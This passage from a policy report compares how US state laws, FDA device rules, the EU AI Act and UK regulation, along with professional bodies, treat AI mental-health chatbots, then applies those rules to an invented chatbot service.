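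The FDA can infer an app's intended use from advertising and other statements by the company, so the word "wellness" on a store page doesn't settle whether the app is a medical device. The label won't do much to support an exemption if the app's advertisements show a woman recovering from panic disorder. A federal exemption also doesn't affect state law. A chatbot that makes only wellness claims could still be a mental-health chatbot under Utah law if a reasonable person would believe it can help manage anxiety.

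On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee about evidence before release, monitoring after release, and labelling. Its questions began with a hypothetical prescription product for adults with depression, then turned to non-prescription versions and versions for children. Clinician oversight is easiest to arrange for the prescription product, because the prescriber has already examined the patient and can follow up.

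Moen reports that the committee recommended explicitly telling users they are interacting with AI, and that it listed "escalation and safety-net protocols" among the things a device's labelling should cover. Escalation could mean a clinician on call or only a phone number, and labelling doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA. Before relying on a claim that a chatbot is "FDA authorised", a clinic should look up the chatbot in the agency's public database and check the exact use the authorisation covers.

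### Oversight rules in the EU and UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a danger that the Illinois Act doesn't mention. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each of a health chatbot's replies, so a well-designed on-the-loop system could comply.

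A chatbot is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if its purpose is on a list that includes emergency patient triage. A general chatbot that people happen to use for emotional support probably falls outside both categories. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

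The UK has no general AI statute. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, decides whether a digital mental-health product is a medical device based on the maker's intended purpose and what the software does. Device rules would normally cover software that assesses a patient's depression and adjusts treatment, but not a digital leaflet about low mood.

### What the professions ask for, and the objections

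In 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses. According to TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots*, it wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness, and to require developers to build chatbots that recognise high-risk behaviour and refer people to help. It also wants mandatory safety and performance monitoring for any healthcare-focused chatbot. This monitoring would do little about general-purpose chatbots, which provide much of the emotional support people get from chatbots.

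Scult and colleagues note that APA's 2025 guidance calls for substantive clinician oversight. APA also recommends that every app give immediate contact details for human-staffed services, such as the 988 crisis line, and persistently disclose that the user is talking to AI. It warns that the word "therapist" is unregulated in most states, which explains why several legislatures began by regulating what a chatbot may call itself.

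Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Therabot's trial gives this claim some support, but it tested only one chatbot and staff read every reply, so its good result is weak evidence about the products Nevada bans.

A more worrying possibility is that people will turn to less supervised chatbots. Grow Therapy presents its coach as practice between sessions, not as treatment, but Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication includes guidance, reassurance and empathy in a professional setting. A therapist who offered the coach in Illinois would probably break the law, even if they received alerts and could read the transcripts. The therapist's client could instead discuss the same problem with an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot,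 whose maker would probably break no therapy law so long as it didn't offer or advertise therapy. Many people already use AI this way, without a clinician. The AMA's letters cite a finding that 58% of Americans who had turned to AI for help with their mental health didn't go on to contact a provider.

No one knows how often a ban leads clients to switch from a clinic's tool to a general-purpose chatbot. Researchers could estimate this by asking clients in Illinois and a neighbouring state without a ban which chatbots they use, ideally both before and after a clinic withdraws its tool. The objection is weak if most clients wait for their next session, but if most use a general-purpose chatbot instead, the Illinois ban has made them less safe in cases where the clinic's tool was good.

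Required review can also become a formality. Illinois requires "review and approval" of an AI-drafted treatment plan but doesn't set a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a test of whether the reviewer notices mistakes. A therapist who spends 20 seconds on each of 100 plans may comply with the Act's wording while catching few errors. The therapist would still be fully responsible for the outcome. Instead of a signature, regulators could ask for results from tests that measure how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. A clinic can run such tests now, and would be in a much better position after an incident if it could show that its reviewers catch 80% of serious errors.

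### The invented service under these rules

Suppose the invented service has users in every US state. Its legal position depends heavily on whether it is a general health chatbot or a tool clinics give their therapy clients. The entries below are the most natural readings of the texts, not settled law.

| Rule | General health chatbot | Clinic's tool for therapy clients |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Lawful if it doesn't offer or advertise therapy | Therapists can't let it counsel clients |
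| Nevada therapy law | Lawful if its maker neither programs nor presents it as mental-health care | Providers can use it only for administration |
| Utah chatbot law | Applies if users would reasonably expect help with a mental-health condition | Applies, and permits the tool |
| New York and California companion laws | Apply if it builds a continuing relationship | The same test applies, even with a therapist involved |
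| US device law | Doesn't apply if it makes only wellness claims and is low-risk | Applies if the tool's purpose is to treat a disorder |

The service can operate in all these states as a general chatbot, but it has to be careful how it markets itself. An advertisement that promises "therapy in your pocket" would create legal problems in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee.

Some of the safety features recommended earlier could also bring the chatbot under the legal definition of a companion. A note that carries a suicide warning into the next chat means the system remembers earlier sessions, and a check-in about the user's mood may count as an unprompted question about emotions. The operator would do better to keep both features and meet New York's and California's duties for companions everywhere. It already has a detector and crisis contacts, so it would mostly need to add a few notices and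 a web page.

A clinic using the service would need different versions in different states. In Utah, the service could chat with clients between sessions while therapists receive alerts. In Illinois and Nevada, the clinic would have to turn the chat off and use the software only for tasks such as scheduling and billing. The operator would also need a rule for clients who travel. Utah's law applies to anyone in the state when they use the chatbot, so the operator can't rely on the address in a client's file. If the chat has to close because of a client's location, the screen should still show crisis contacts and a way to reach the therapist.
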